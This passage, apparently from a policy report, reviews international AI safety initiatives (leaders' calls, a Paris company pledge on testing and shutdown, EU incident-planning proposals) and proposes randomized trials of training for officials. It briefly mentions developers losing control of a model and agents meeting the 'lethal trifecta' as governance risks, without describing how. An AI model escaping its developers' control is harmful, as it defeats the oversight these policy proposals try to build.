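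Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could hold developers liable under existing laws on AI and computer crime. That is a fair criticism of the European Commission's president, who signed the call and has enforcement powers, but it applies much less to Kenya or Moldova.

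### What followed

Nine more countries signed soon after. On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, reported on an online meeting of leaders about the next steps. In The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, he suggests that interested countries start with a pilot scheme for securely sharing reports of incidents, including near misses that caused no harm, as aviation does. Governments could begin with reports from their own departments, without a developer's permission. Australia, for example, could contribute a report on the Medicare breach.

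Ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, then made promises related to the first request by signing a "Paris call for AI safety and security" with Canada, France, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Five of the six governments had also signed the September call, but this does not show that one call led to the other. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that President Macron later said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had joined, and proposed making acceptance of the principles a condition of market access.

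Progress at the UN is slower. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that Guterres asked the Barbados summit for a framework by next year. But in his closing appeal, quoted by dpa-AFX, he asked governments only to "begin discussions".

Some European governments have specified the expertise they lack. Before the first European Council meeting on AI, Finland and Estonia wrote that Europe needs an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models and a plan for serious incidents. Hungary proposed a network of national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model, and a team of independent evaluators who already have security clearance. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* describes both documents, citing Politico. A contact point would cost almost nothing, and governments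 could test whether it works with one exercise.

None of these steps yet gives a poorer country an evaluator or a right to see evaluation results. The documents are also biased, because governments write them for each other and for the press. A government is more likely to say that it lacks access to models than to admit that its ministers would not understand the results.

### How good the evidence is, and how to improve it

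No form of advice in this table has a measured effect on officials' decisions about AI.

| Form | Case | What is known about the outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short briefing | ControlAI in Canada | Members signed a statement; hearings followed | Reported usefulness |
| Demonstration | TAIDE in Taiwan | One minister found hands-on work valuable | Reported usefulness, from a single unusual official |
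| Training course | AISI's course for civil servants | Over 400 people reached; high demand | Plausible guess |
| Crisis exercise | American exercise in 2024 | A playbook followed | Plausible guess |

A course with more applicants than places would make a good trial. The organisers could draw lots for the first session and let everyone else attend three months later. Before the second session, both groups would review two invented tenders. One would offer an agent that meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta. The other would offer a fairly safe chatbot with an alarming test result that is irrelevant to its intended use. Officials would pass only if they stopped the first purchase and approved the second. Without the second tender, a course that frightened officials into rejecting everything would look like a success.

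The number of officials needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates without and with the course. If 40% of untrained officials and 60% of trained ones passed, n would be 7.85 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or about 95. A course that reaches 400 people could therefore support four groups, with one waiting and the others receiving a written note, a briefing or the full course. If colleagues in the same office are likely to share the material, the organisers should assign whole offices to each group, which would require more people.

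Exercises need a different test because they are meant to make an organisation respond faster. A government could run an exercise in a randomly chosen half of its agencies. Some months later, with the agency heads' agreement, it could send a mock warning about an AI agent to every agency's public security inbox and time how long the news takes to reach the national AI safety institute (nine days in the Medicare case).
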